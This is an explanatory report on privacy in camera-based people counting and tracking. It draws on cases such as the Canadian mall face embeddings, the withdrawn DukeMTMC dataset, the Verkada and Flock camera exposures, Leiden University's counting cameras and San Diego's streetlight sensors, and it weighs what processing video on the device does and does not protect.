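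The random number changed whenever someone left the camera's view and came back, so it couldn't link two visits. But someone with the database, FaceNet and a photograph of a shopper could have used the embeddings to search for her visits, as with the American market's archive. The commissioners found no evidence that either company tried to identify anyone. However, Mappedin couldn't explain why it had collected this data, and said that the person responsible for the code had left. It described the server as decommissioned, but the server was easy to restart with all the data still on it.

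Cadillac Fairview had also given the commissioners an expert opinion from an engineering professor, who concluded that the stored estimates were anonymous. He had worked from parts of the program code and some correspondence, all supplied by the company's lawyers, and didn't consider what was in Mappedin's database. An operator who wants to be sure that a device sends only totals therefore has to check the data received from it.

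If each directory had sent only the number of visitors per hour in each age group, most of this would not have happened, because there would have been no face database. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that age and gender estimates would not be personal information on their own. The estimates became personal information because Mappedin stored them with an embedding, a place and a time.

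Mappedin also kept sixteen one-hour videos, three of them with sound, from two malls where the companies had calibrated the software. Storing only totals from the software would not have addressed the privacy risk of these videos. Anyone setting up a counter needs something to check its results against, and this is often video, as in a study that counted bus passengers with depth images.

Cadillac Fairview switched the software off on July 31, 2018, and later deleted the data, except for anything it needed for legal purposes. It disputed the findings and refused to promise to ask for visitors' express consent if it used the software again.

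### A campus recording that outlived its withdrawal

DukeMTMC, one of the collections in the face-blurring experiment, contains footage that researchers recorded at Duke University in March 2014. Eight cameras near the chapel each filmed for about 85 minutes while students were changing classes. The researchers published the footage in 2016 so that others could test software for tracking people from camera to camera. It includes more than 7,000 single-camera tracks and over 2,000 people, according to *Multi-camera Multi-Object Tracking* (2017). Only two of the cameras had overlapping views, so the software had to recognise people again after they crossed a blind spot.

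*A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), an article in Duke's student newspaper, The Chronicle, reports that the university's ethics board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space", with data available only on request. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the footage on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, apologised in a letter to The Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), and wrote that he had failed to consult the board "at critical junctures". He said that his team had put up posters at every entrance to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and that nobody had asked. He also wrote that he had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in who the people were.

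Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, analysed over 100 papers that used the footage. He found work by the Chinese companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk, two Chinese military universities, Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security. The Chronicle pointed out that The New York Times had named the four Chinese companies as suppliers of face-recognition software to Chinese police who were tracking Uyghurs.

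These organisations used the footage to measure how well their software matched people across cameras. Nothing suggests that any of them was looking for particular students, and nobody can say how much the footage contributed to any system in use. But pictures of about 1,600 of the people filmed also ended up in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for developing face recognition, a field in which Tomasi said he had never worked.

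Duke took the website down on April 25, 2019, by which time researchers in many countries had copies. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers published after the withdrawal that used the data. At least 116 of them used derived collections, which other researchers had made from the original. One of these collections, DukeMTMC-ReID, was still free for anyone to download. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, the same researchers examined nearly 1,000 papers citing DukeMTMC and two collections of faces. They list derived data as a problem, along with derived models, which keep what they learned from the pictures even after the pictures are deleted.

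Researchers were still using the pictures in 2026, twelve years after the recording. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) used them to test a new training formula. *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (Fernando, Dombawala and colleagues, 2026) used them to test a system for surveillance cameras. The system first compares people's appearance and, if the match is unclear, has an AI model describe their clothes and compares the descriptions too. It needed this extra step for 39.3% of 2,228 searches, and its top match was the right person 90.5% of the time (rank-1 accuracy). *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) notes that the collection "is not public" but also reports testing a method on it.

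After the story was published, former students and a library employee asked The Chronicle how they could find out whether they were in the footage. The newspaper couldn't tell them, according to its article *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019), because it couldn't find a list of the people filmed and didn't know whether one existed. Tracking research doesn't require names, and leaving them out made it harder for strangers to identify students, but also for students to find their own pictures and have them removed.

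An hourly count of people crossing the quad would have exposed nobody, but researchers couldn't have used it to improve tracking. Processing the video on the cameras and keeping only the counts wouldn't have helped either, because the researchers needed the video itself. Edge devices also depend on collections like this one, since a counting camera that stores nothing may run software trained on stored pictures of other people. Fernando and colleagues' system, for example, recognises people with a network that others had trained on pictures from outside a campus supermarket.

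### A break-in through the vendor

The Californian company Verkada sells security cameras to schools, hospitals and other organisations. Customers watch live and recorded video through Verkada's website, Command, and the recordings are stored on Amazon's cloud servers. A feature called People Analytics lets customers look through pictures of everyone their cameras have recorded, filter them by gender or clothing colour, and search by face.

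On March 8, 2021, an intruder took over a Verkada support account with administrator rights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), Verkada had failed to take proper precautions while updating a support server. The intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, young children playing and prisoners in their cells. They copied several gigabytes of data, including recorded video, still images, audio and floor plans, and ran searches with People Analytics. They then told the news media, and Verkada learned of the break-in when a journalist asked for comment.

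The intruder in the Verkada break-in could have opened more than 150,000 live cameras and did open thousands, some for 90 minutes or more. The opened cameras belonged to 97 customers, according to Verkada's *Summary* of its incident report, out of about 6,000 at the time. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described video from more than 150,000 cameras as compromised, but that figure includes every camera the intruder could have opened.

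The intruder also sent commands to the cameras themselves. Cloudflare, an internet company that had Verkada cameras in its offices, confirms in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* that its cameras could be accessed through a remote root shell, which gives complete control of a device. Cloudflare shut down all of its Verkada cameras.

If the cameras had produced only totals, the intruder would have found no recordings to copy or pictures to search. They might still have been able to watch live video, as anyone who could log in to the on-device counter tested at UNSW could.

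Verkada had received warnings before the larger break-in of March 2021. In December 2020, a different intruder installed malware on an old server used to build camera software, and Amazon's security staff noticed it more than two weeks later. Verkada's logs were too incomplete for investigators to establish whether that intruder had taken any data. In February 2021, consultants gave the company a list of serious security gaps.

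The US government sued Verkada in August 2024 after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Verkada settled for $2.95 million. The amount is a poor measure of the harm the break-in did to the people on camera, because it was partly for marketing emails that gave recipients no way to unsubscribe. Under the settlement's security terms, Verkada must use multi-factor authentication, test its systems every year and certify its compliance annually for twenty years, according to JD Supra's *Camera Company Will Pay $2.95 Million to Settle Security Claims*.

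### A month of video without a password

In December 2025, Benn Jordan, a technologist and YouTuber, and Jon Gaines, a security researcher, found the video streams and control panels of at least 60 people-tracking cameras on the internet with no login. They found many of them through a search engine for internet-connected devices. The cameras were Condors, which turn and zoom automatically to follow people and are sold by Flock Safety, an American company best known for number-plate cameras. Anyone could watch live, download 30 days of recordings and change settings, according to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*. To check, a reporter stood under a camera in Bakersfield, California, while colleagues hundreds of miles away watched the stream.

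In Brookhaven, Georgia, one exposed camera zoomed in on a man rollerblading along a bike path, and minutes later he appeared on another further down. The viewers linked the two parts of his route by eye, without re-identification software. Jordan said he had also used freely available investigation tools to identify specific people in the footage.

Flock Safety confirmed the exposure in *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), blaming a debugging interface that had been temporarily accessible on a "very small number" of cameras. In an email to police departments, quoted in WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, the company said the cameras had been part of a test with mobile phone networks. According to Nieland's *Vendor error 'exposed' some Cedar Rapids police cameras* (2025), police in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, acknowledged that at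 least one of their downtown cameras was affected, but nobody could say for how long.

The accounts differ on how much outsiders could do. Flock denies that the interface allowed camera control, while WPTV reported that people could delete video. Both could be true if "control" means steering the camera. Flock's statement doesn't mention deletion or settings.

Flock also argued that the video was comparable to what anyone could see from a public road. That is reasonable for a single glance, but a passer-by doesn't see the same spot every hour for a month. Jordan told WPTV that the recordings could show that a particular woman walked alone on a forest trail at seven in the evening. The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the exposure as actual harm, not just a risk, partly because the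 footage showed unattended children.

According to Flock, the interface gave no access to its cloud. This suggests that outsiders got the recordings from the cameras, so keeping video on the device didn't protect it. If the cameras had stored only totals, outsiders could not have downloaded a month of recordings, although an open live stream would still have shown whoever was passing.

### Access with permission

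Flock employees opened cameras at a community centre in Dunwoody, Georgia, according to audit logs reported in AJC's *Residents raised concerns after Flock employees accessed community center cameras* (2026). They had valid accounts and, according to Flock, the city's permission. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that the cameras covered areas including a children's gymnastics room and a swimming pool, and that the employees were demonstrating Flock's products to police departments elsewhere. A resident, Jason Hunyar, found out by requesting the access logs under public records law.

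Flock denied that its staff were spying on children and said that Dunwoody had joined a programme that allowed such demonstrations. Nothing in the logs disproves this. But Flock had told the public on its website that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", and parents at the pool had no reason to expect the cameras there to be used in a sales demonstration. Flock stopped using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations and said it would train staff to use more public places, such as retail car parks, and the city renewed its contract.

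Police officers have authorised access too, and they have used Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people instead of cars. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that their search terms included clothing, build and sometimes race. If a camera sent only a total, police couldn't use it to search for a heavy-set man in a black and white hat, and a salesperson would have little to show in a demonstration.

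### Where edge processing makes a difference

Edge processing can be most effective against theft and accidental exposure, but only if the device deletes the video as soon as it has counted the people in it. If a month of recordings is kept on the camera instead of a cloud server, an intruder could still steal them.

Edge processing does less to stop vendors from keeping too much data. The mall directories analysed faces locally, but the embeddings still went to the contractor. Preventing that requires a strict limit on what the device can send, checked by someone other than the vendor.

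The choice of camera has almost no effect on research releases. Tomasi's team wanted footage and would have used any equipment that could record it. If the researchers had followed the ethics board's conditions, they would have recorded indoors and kept the footage off the public website.

Stronger passwords and encryption do little against people who are authorised to view the footage. A device that produces only totals gives them no video to watch, unless it also has a live view for installation and repairs. If it does, the operator has to decide who may open the live view and log everyone who does. Dunwoody's residents learned about the demonstrations only because such a log existed and the law let one of them read it.

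## What does processing video on the camera remove, and what does it leave?

Supporters of edge processing argue that the safest way to protect video is to delete it on the device that recorded it. *A Privacy Preserving System for AI-assisted Video Analytics* (Lachner, Rausch and Dustdar, 2021) points out that many applications need only facts extracted from the video. It gives the example of a researcher during the pandemic who wants to know how many people in an area aren't wearing masks, which requires the count and the location but not the footage.

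Stated in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A doorway counter needs each frame only until it has found the people in it, and each track only until the person has crossed the line.
2. A small computer in or beside the camera can do this work accurately enough for the count to be useful.
3. The device can therefore delete frames and tracks within seconds and send out only totals.
4. Nobody can intercept data on the network or copy it from a server if the device never sends it, so the vendor and the cloud host hold nothing about individuals.
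5. Nobody can steal, search or reuse a recording that the device has already deleted, and a court can't make an operator hand over footage that doesn't exist.
6. The totals reveal little or nothing about any one person.

If all six premises are true, a camera that counts people poses far less privacy risk to passers-by than one that sends video to a server. The last premise has exceptions, since a count of one in an office at midnight describes a single person. A group at the University of Cambridge set out to test whether a small computer can count people well enough.

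### A counter on a Raspberry Pi

*DeepDish* (Danish, Brazauskas and colleagues, 2020) describes a counter built from a small camera and a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap computer on a single circuit board. The team meant to use it to count people entering and leaving a building for fire safety, but the pandemic ended the pilot.

The device shrinks each frame to 300 by 300 pixels, detects the people in it, computes an embedding of 128 numbers for each person, and discards the frame. It then tracks people across a line, and deletes a person's track after failing to find them in 30 consecutive frames.

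The time it takes to process a frame depends on the number of people in view, n:

T(n) = 130 + 36n milliseconds

The device takes 202 milliseconds to process a frame with two people in view, so it manages about five frames a second. With ten people, it manages two. The slowdown affects privacy as well as accuracy, because embeddings kept for 30 frames after a person leaves last six seconds at five frames a second and 15 seconds at two.

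These speeds required running the processor faster than its normal setting, which raised the power draw from 6 to 8.5 watts. To measure accuracy, the researchers filmed seven volunteers walking in and out of an office for two minutes. For each ten-second interval, they subtracted the number of people going one way from the number going the other, then compared the results with a manual count. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a set-up like the live counter scored 0.948, and a larger detector on a powerful graphics processor scored 0.968.

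The gap is small, but the test was easy. Danish and colleagues tried more than 450 configurations on two short videos, so the best scores probably overstate the system's accuracy. They also used cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two series but not their magnitude, so a counter that missed exactly half the people in every interval would still score 1.

Two years later, Danish, Verma and colleagues rewrote the software and plugged in a Google Coral, a small accelerator for neural networks (*DeepDish on a diet*, 2022). The new version processed about ten frames a second and used around 6.3 watts. They measured it with multi-object tracking accuracy, a stricter score that drops with every missed person, false detection and switched number in each frame. On a short video of a campus, a workstation with a large graphics processor scored 63.2%, while the Raspberry Pi reached no more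 than about 50%. A doorway counter can tolerate some of those errors because it only has to follow each person across one line.

The same team also tested how much the embeddings helped by replacing the network that computes them with a dummy that returned the same numbers for everybody. On one street video, tracking accuracy was 40.8% with the dummy and between 41.2% and 41.4% with real embeddings. A study by He and colleagues found a similar result with another tracker, so there is some evidence from two systems that a counter can work without embeddings and lose little accuracy.

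*Real-Time AI-Driven People Tracking and Counting Using Overhead Cameras* (2024) reports 97% accuracy at 20 to 27 frames a second on a low-power edge computer. Marzani and colleagues cite a later Cambridge system, Cerberus (2024), that counts and locates people in a crowd by detecting faces on edge devices. Face detection locates faces without identifying them. But a camera that can see faces would reveal more to a hacker than one that looks down on heads.

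DeepDish sent out only crossing events and running totals. In 2020, its designers planned to use LoRaWAN, a long-range radio network for simple sensors, and offered its slowness as a privacy assurance because it couldn't practically carry images. But the project's final report, *CDBB West Cambridge Digital Twin* by Brazauskas, Danish and colleagues (2022), listed DeepDish as a Wi-Fi device. It still discarded all image data, but Wi-Fi can easily carry video, so only the software now prevented images from being sent. Even a slow link isn't a complete safeguard, because it could carry DeepDish's embeddings, which at four bytes a number take up 512 bytes each, far less than a photograph.

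### Following people between cameras without sending video

To measure crowd flow, an operator has to match people between cameras, which is impossible with only total counts. In *REVAMP2T*, Neff, Mendieta and colleagues (2019) designed a system that does this without sending video. They considered three threats: an outsider who intercepts network traffic, an insider with authorised access, and someone who gets hold of the device. In response, they required the device to destroy each image after processing it and never write one to permanent storage, and they required the system to match people by general appearance instead of face recognition.

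Each camera has its own small computer with a graphics processor. When a woman walks into view, the software locates her joints and computes an embedding of 1,280 numbers. It compares this with the embeddings of people the same camera has just captured near that spot. If none is similar enough, the device gives her a new ID number and sends her embedding to a server, which compares it with embeddings from the other cameras. If the server finds a match, it sends the result to the device.

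While one camera is following a person, the server stops the others from matching her. Once she has been out of view for a set number of frames, the camera's computer deletes her entry and notifies the server, which then lets other cameras match her again. The server has to keep her embedding during this gap so that the next camera has something to compare her with. Neff and colleagues write that the system forgets people when no part of it is actively tracking them, but they set no time limit. The operator can choose how many people the databases hold.

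The researchers tested the method on the footage of Duke students from 2014. They used a score called IDF1, which combines precision (P), the share of the system's matches that were right, with recall (R), the share of possible matches that it made:

IDF1 = 2PR / (P + R)

REVAMP2T scored 74.8%. A precision of 90% and a recall of 64%, for example, would give that result. DeepCC, a leading system that worked on recordings and could use both earlier and later footage, scored 79.1%. REVAMP2T's matches were rarely wrong, with a precision above 90% on every camera. Most of the matches it missed were of people the detector hadn't found.

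It also used 34.4 watts, compared with 200 for DeepCC on one large graphics processor, and handled more than twice as many frames a second. The researchers estimated that edge processing for 64 cameras would cost $49,800, while sending the video to a central server would cost $91,800. An operator may therefore choose edge processing to save money, regardless of its effect on privacy.

### Why embeddings protect people less than totals

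An embedding reveals little about what a person looks like or who they are to someone who only reads the numbers. Neff and colleagues go further, claiming that it has "zero meaning outside the constraints of our system", so nobody who obtains one can learn either. But an insider with a photograph of a colleague can use the system's own network to search the server for her, as with the American market's archive. The insider can also follow number 47 from camera to camera without learning her name.

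An outsider who copied the server's database would also need the neural network, and the researchers published the project's code. The system sent its data over Wi-Fi, and its designers left encrypting it to future work. An eavesdropper on that Wi-Fi network might not have seen any pictures, but could have collected embeddings.

Totals are much safer than embeddings because they discard the differences between people. If 212 people come through a door in an hour, the total is the same whoever they were, so no calculation can identify them from it. Embeddings preserve those differences, so people can use them to answer new questions later. For example, someone who has January's embeddings can decide in March to trace a visitor.

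Edge systems can also collect more as they develop. *YUTELA* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the same university group, which connected 31 existing security cameras at a college campus, a dining complex, a public market and an arts centre to edge computers, one at each site. The computers look for unusual behaviour. They send a central server numerical features, object numbers, rectangles, movements and head counts, labelled with the site and camera, and the server compares new data with historical records. "Edge processing" is a fair description, since the system doesn't need to send continuous video, but a buyer who heard only that phrase might not expect a central database of people's movements as well as head counts.

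### Poses and pictures with the people erased

*Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from China Telecom's AI institute, proposes a camera to detect falls, smoking and bullying in places where ordinary video would be unacceptable, such as toilets, changing rooms and hospital wards. The earlier version sent only text alerts, such as a warning of a suspected fight, which left managers unable to judge what had happened. The new version sends more information so that they can see a reconstruction.

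The camera detects each person, assigns them a number and marks their joints. It then erases the people from the picture, leaving an image of the room. It draws simplified figures in the same poses on this background and computes an embedding of the artificial scene. It sends the joint positions, background picture and embedding to the cloud, along with the camera, frame and time they came from. AI models in the cloud then label the behaviour and generate an animation of it.

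Song and colleagues write that it is mathematically certain that nobody could reconstruct the original image or identify a person from this data, but they give no proof and report no experiments. The claim is more plausible for faces and clothes than for identity. The camera computes the embedding after removing the people from the image, so if the removal works, the embedding can't contain their faces. But the camera also sends the joint positions, and Joseph and Peleg's network recognised people in different clothes from very similar data. Song and colleagues also describe protecting the data with random noise, but their equations for what the camera sends don't include any.

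Detection errors are a more immediate danger. The camera can erase only the people it detects, so anyone it misses stays in the supposedly empty background picture. If it missed someone in 1% of frames and sent ten frames a second, it would transmit a picture of that person about every ten seconds. In a changing room, even one such picture would be serious. If a counter that sends only totals misses someone, it reports a wrong number.

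### Who loses access to the data

The table compares the layouts for six people who might misuse the data. The video column shows what each person could obtain, and the other two show whether the risk falls, stays or moves when the camera sends less. The entries apply to a device that deletes whatever it doesn't send.

| Who | Camera sends video | Camera sends tracks or embeddings | Camera sends only totals |
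|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Live video, unless it is encrypted | Falls: no pictures, but people may be traceable | Falls: only how busy the place is |
| Cloud intruder | Live video and stored recordings | Falls: no pictures, but searchable records | Falls: only past totals |
| Vendor employee | Video on the vendor's servers | Falls on the server; stays if they can log in to cameras | Moves from the server to remote logins and updates |
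| Operator | Live video and stored recordings | Falls for watching people; stays for following them | Moves from stored footage to the camera's settings |
| Police with a legal order | Stored recordings | Falls: no footage, but a person can still be searched for | Falls for past events; may stay for future ones |
| Someone who takes over the camera | Live video | Stays | Stays |

Processing video on the camera helps most against someone who breaks into the cloud system, and less against an eavesdropper, because good encryption already stops most people from reading intercepted video.

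A legal order can't recover what the device has deleted, even if the operator is willing to cooperate. But the camera is still there, and where the law allows it, police can ask or order the operator to start recording future visitors.

Sending less data does not protect against an attacker who takes over the camera. The attacker may find more there than on an ordinary camera, because a counter that computes embeddings also contains software for recognising people.

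### What stays on the device

A camera that sends only totals still has to hold video briefly. In the 2022 version of DeepDish, each frame took about 0.4 seconds to pass through the software, and roughly four frames were in memory at a time. Unplugging the device to steal it would erase those frames, because ordinary memory empties without power, but someone who controlled the running software could copy each frame as it arrived.

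Data can stay in memory longer when a place is busy. At the dining complex that Yao and colleagues studied, processing ran as much as 37 seconds behind the cameras. A promise to delete footage "immediately after analysis" could therefore mean a fraction of a second on one system and more than half a minute on another.

Some designs can also store video locally. In one by Lachner and colleagues, a second small computer beside the camera passes on the extracted numbers and can store video "if needed". Applications can query only the database that receives the numbers, and they need a key for each kind of information, so an app with permission to read head counts can't reach the video. These controls don't protect the recordings from someone who steals the second computer or logs in to it.

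Engineers installing a counter need live pictures to see what it is doing. DeepDish could show the camera view on a monitor or a web page, with a rectangle and number on each person and a line tracing where they had walked. The 2020 design allowed access only through a private, password-protected Wi-Fi network with no internet connection, so an intruder would have had to come close to the device. The debugging interface on Flock Safety's exposed cameras was not restricted in this way.

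Remote updates create another risk, because whoever controls them may be able to change what a device looks for or what it sends, at every site at once. Over 170 hours, the central server in Yao and colleagues' system retrained its behaviour models 101 times and sent the results back to the edge computers. Those updates only adjusted the software to each camera's surroundings, but Lachner and colleagues expect service providers to install new analysis software whenever an application needs information that the original design didn't include.

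Operators can't just refuse updates, because updates also fix security flaws. Edge processing makes it harder to keep everything updated, because it replaces one server with many small computers. Suppose a university has 200 cameras, and each has a 1% chance of missing an important fix, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 receive it is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. A camera that misses the fix normally exposes only one doorway, whereas a badly protected video server could expose all of them. That advantage disappears if the same password or management account opens every camera, as the support account did at Verkada.

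Even without an intruder or an update, an administrator can often turn on a video stream in the camera's settings, perhaps after a theft. If an operator adds an edge computer to an existing security camera, as at the four American sites, the camera can keep sending video to a recorder while the new computer counts people.

### What a device can prove about its software

Secure boot and signed firmware make it harder to replace a counter's software secretly. With secure boot, the processor checks a digital signature on the first program it loads, using a key the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware. That program checks the next one, and so on until the counter is running. Signed firmware extends the check to updates, so the device rejects any the vendor hasn't approved.

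These signature checks would stop a thief from installing unapproved software on a stolen camera. They don't show that the approved software deletes anything. A vendor can sign a version that uploads video, and so can an intruder who steals the signing key. An attacker may also reinstall an old version that has a genuine signature and a known flaw, unless the device blocks older versions. Checking the signature at start-up also doesn't stop someone from exploiting a flaw while the program is running.

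Remote attestation goes further by letting an outsider check which software a device has loaded. The device computes a hash of each program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program does. It combines the fingerprints in order:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(program))

Here H is the hash function, m is the running result, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The device uses a key locked inside its hardware to sign the final result and a random number that the checker has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The checker then works out what the result should be for the approved programs and compares it with the signed result.

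A match is good evidence that the device started with those programs. Someone still has to read the source code to learn whether the programs delete the video, and confirm that this code produces exactly the same programs. Attestation on the Canadian mall directories would have confirmed that they were running Mappedin's software, even though that software sent out embeddings. The check must also cover the settings, because an approved program may send totals under one setting and video under another. People walking through the door can't carry out these checks themselves, so they depend on someone independent to do it.

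A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory separate from the device's other software. If a counter ran entirely inside one, an intruder who took over the rest of the device couldn't read the video frames from memory. But if the ordinary operating system handles the camera's output, the intruder can copy the frames before they reach the enclave. The enclave hardware may also have flaws that leak protected data.

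Size is another obstacle. De Coninck, Wang and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Visual Analysis*, note that enclaves have severe memory limits, and that it is expensive to put a computer capable of full video analysis in every camera. They propose a compromise, in which a small network on the camera distorts each frame and a larger one in the cloud looks for people in the result. They train the distorting network against a second network that tries to restore the original picture:

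L = L_detection − L_restoration

L_detection is the detector's error on the distorted frame, and L_restoration is the difference between the original and the restored picture. Training minimises L, so it favours distortions that keep people detectable but make the picture hard to restore.

The detector's average precision on distorted frames was between 71% and 93%, depending on the camera, when its results on the original frames were treated as correct. De Coninck and colleagues then trained other software on distorted pictures to recognise attributes such as age, gender and clothing. Its average accuracy was between 50% and 67%, compared with 65% to 83% on the originals and 50% for guessing. The distortion therefore hides a lot, but not everything on some cameras. The researchers didn't test whether software could match the same person across distorted pictures, which matters more for tracking.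 The method also sends every distorted frame to the cloud, so a stronger attack developed later could reveal more from any that someone had kept.

A simpler safeguard is to restrict what can leave the camera. An operator could put a separate device, outside the vendor's control, between the camera and the internet to pass on only short messages in a fixed format. Hourly totals for two directions, at four bytes each, come to 192 bytes a day. A DeepDish embedding takes up 512 bytes and a REVAMP2T embedding 5,120. Someone who had taken over the camera could still hide a little information in false totals, but they would need nearly three days to send a single DeepDish embedding. The restriction works only if data has no other way out of the camera, such as a mobile connection or a removable memory card.

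## Does a camera installed for counting go on doing only that?

Most counting cameras can do more than count, and whoever controls their settings can usually enable those other functions. Function creep is the use of a system for purposes other than its original one. The operator may find new uses for the totals, as managers at Leiden University in the Netherlands did, or someone may get more than totals from the camera, as police in San Diego did with sensors the city had bought for traffic planning.

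### Leiden's "classroom scanners"

In June 2020, Leiden University was preparing to reopen partly during the Covid-19 pandemic and asked visitors to register. Many ignored the forms, and porters sometimes spent hours typing in the data. The University Services Department, which runs the buildings, proposed cameras over the entrances to count people automatically. In *The reconstruction of #Cameragate*, Kloosterman and Reid (2022), who write for the university's newspaper, Mare, describe these events using documents that the university released under freedom of information law.

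The department had planned "continuous occupancy monitoring" in 2019, before the pandemic. In August 2020 it ordered several dozen cameras made by Xovis, a Swiss company. A privacy officer first advised that the university needed no data processing agreement as long as the system couldn't identify anyone. She changed her mind after reading the supplier's description, because the cameras did hold personal data briefly. She asked for an agreement, a privacy statement and signs telling people about the counters, but the department never put up the signs. The agreement is dated one day before a second privacy officer sent his comments. The university says the date is a mistake and that the agreement took his comments into account.

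The second officer also asked why the department didn't use infrared scanners, which process no personal data. The department replied that it needed the most accurate counts possible because of Covid. Two months later, it asked for €300,000 to put a camera above every lecture hall, in a proposal that didn't mention Covid. By then it was also using the totals to adjust cleaning schedules and opening hours. When the plan reached the University Council, which represents staff and students, the pandemic was given as the reason to approve it quickly. By September 2021, the university had 371 cameras above its doors, which cost €600 each.

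Limits on group size applied for only a few weeks at a time, and Kloosterman and Reid found few emails in which the department used the counts to enforce them. In one exchange, a department employee told managers that a lecture was too full, and a manager promised to talk to the lecturer. The employee apologised and said that "this whole thing feels like policing".

All of these new uses needed only totals, so a camera that sent only totals would not have prevented them. Most were harmless, but the count in the overcrowded lecture had consequences for the lecturer, because the timetable showed who was teaching.

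### Level 3, level 1 or level 0

The Xovis cameras film people from above, and software on the device passes on only what its privacy level allows. Kloosterman and Reid (2021), in *Suddenly there are smart cameras everywhere (and they see everything)*, describe four levels. At level 3, the user sees only the number of people who pass. At levels 1 and 2, the user sees moving dots, which may come with details such as height or age. At level 0, which has no restrictions, the user can watch live video and see each person's path.

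A university spokesperson told Mare that the counters "only register numbers". She also said that they were set to privacy level 1, at which people appear as silhouettes. These statements conflict, because a moving silhouette also shows a person's path. The code of an archived login page from August 2021 contained a line setting the privacy level to 0. If that line reflected the actual setting, anyone who logged in at the time could have watched clearly recognisable people. The university was still installing and calibrating the cameras that summer, which may explain the setting, but nobody has confirmed this.

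The setting mattered more because the cameras were close together. In one corridor of the law faculty, a camera hung above every teaching room, a few metres from the next. Each covered about 7.5 by 4.2 metres from the ceiling, so together they could observe almost the whole corridor. Mare's articles describe no case of anyone using the cameras to follow a person.

Outsiders could find the login page by searching for "Xovis Leiden University", and it used an unencrypted connection. The page's code showed some of the camera's settings and a version of the password scrambled with MD5, which attackers have been able to break for many years. The university said that only the supplier held the "master key" needed to lower the privacy level. After Mare warned the university, it took the pages off the public internet and called the risks low.

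Ricardo Catalan, the university's data protection officer, at first saw no need for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that European law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. He reasoned that the cameras held identifiable images for only a split second. In September 2022, after his own investigation, he withdrew that advice. "This assessment was incorrect", he said in *Report on #Cameragate confirms* (Kloosterman, Reid and Beinema, 2022). He added that the privacy team had not been involved enough for him to ask the right questions, and that staff were overloaded during the pandemic.

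An outside firm tested the cameras' security in January 2022 and confirmed the flaws that Mare had found. Xovis fixed them, and a second test in February confirmed the repairs. However, the testers looked only at the risks of logging in, not at what someone with a valid login could do. The university decided against further tests because it saw negligible risk in weaknesses that outsiders couldn't exploit remotely. The tests therefore left out a serious danger, since the Verkada intruder and the Flock Safety employees in Dunwoody all used valid accounts.

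The board switched the cameras off on December 9, 2021, two days after a protest and an urgent letter from 170 social scientists. Over the next year the university carried out a DPIA and revised its agreements, and in January 2023 the board announced that it wanted to turn them back on. Nearly 500 students and lecturers signed a letter against the plan. The University Council voted against it, mainly because of privacy, and the board accepted this non-binding advice in February.

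The university still thought the counts were useful because they could help students find free study places and let staff rebook empty rooms or turn off the heating, according to Leiden University's *Executive Board decision after University Council advice*. Council members objected to using such advanced equipment for a simple headcount, not to these uses of the counts. One member, Ludo Juurlink, argued that only a system without the extra technology could guarantee anonymity (van Loosbroek and Reid, 2023, *The end of #Cameragate*). Better passwords and a completed DPIA couldn't resolve that objection. The university decided to take the cameras down and look for someone elsewhere who could use them.

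### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016, San Diego's city council unanimously approved a contract with the lighting company GE Current to fit energy-saving lamps to about 8,600 streetlights and sensors to about 4,200 of them. Each sensor unit contained cameras, microphones and weather instruments. According to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), city staff wanted data on traffic, parking and pavement use, and chose the sites for their value in planning.

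Each unit analysed its own video. Every five minutes, it converted its latest recordings into short coded records and sent only these to the city's cloud storage. If a red Subaru drove past, the record gave the vehicle's approximate size, direction, speed and time, but not its colour. The city kept these records indefinitely. So far this is the design that supporters of edge processing recommend, but each unit also kept its video for five days before recording over it.

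About a year and a half after the contract was approved, police met other departments to discuss using the streetlights to solve crimes. In August 2018 they asked for video of a homicide. By June 2019 police had used the system in 99 investigations, according to KPBS, a local broadcaster. The San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* (2023) lists 322 instances in which detectives had obtained evidence from the system by the time the city ended the programme in 2020. Detectives described the evidence as critical or helpful in 185 of them (57%).

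Some of the cases strongly support using the cameras. In October 2018, they recorded a masked killer walking away from a robbery for ten blocks, until he took off his mask. In another case, video cleared a driver whose wife had died in a crash that the other motorist blamed on him. Video also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article republished by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. The police figures can't show how many of these crimes detectives would have solved without the streetlights, and the detectives themselves applied the "helpful" label.

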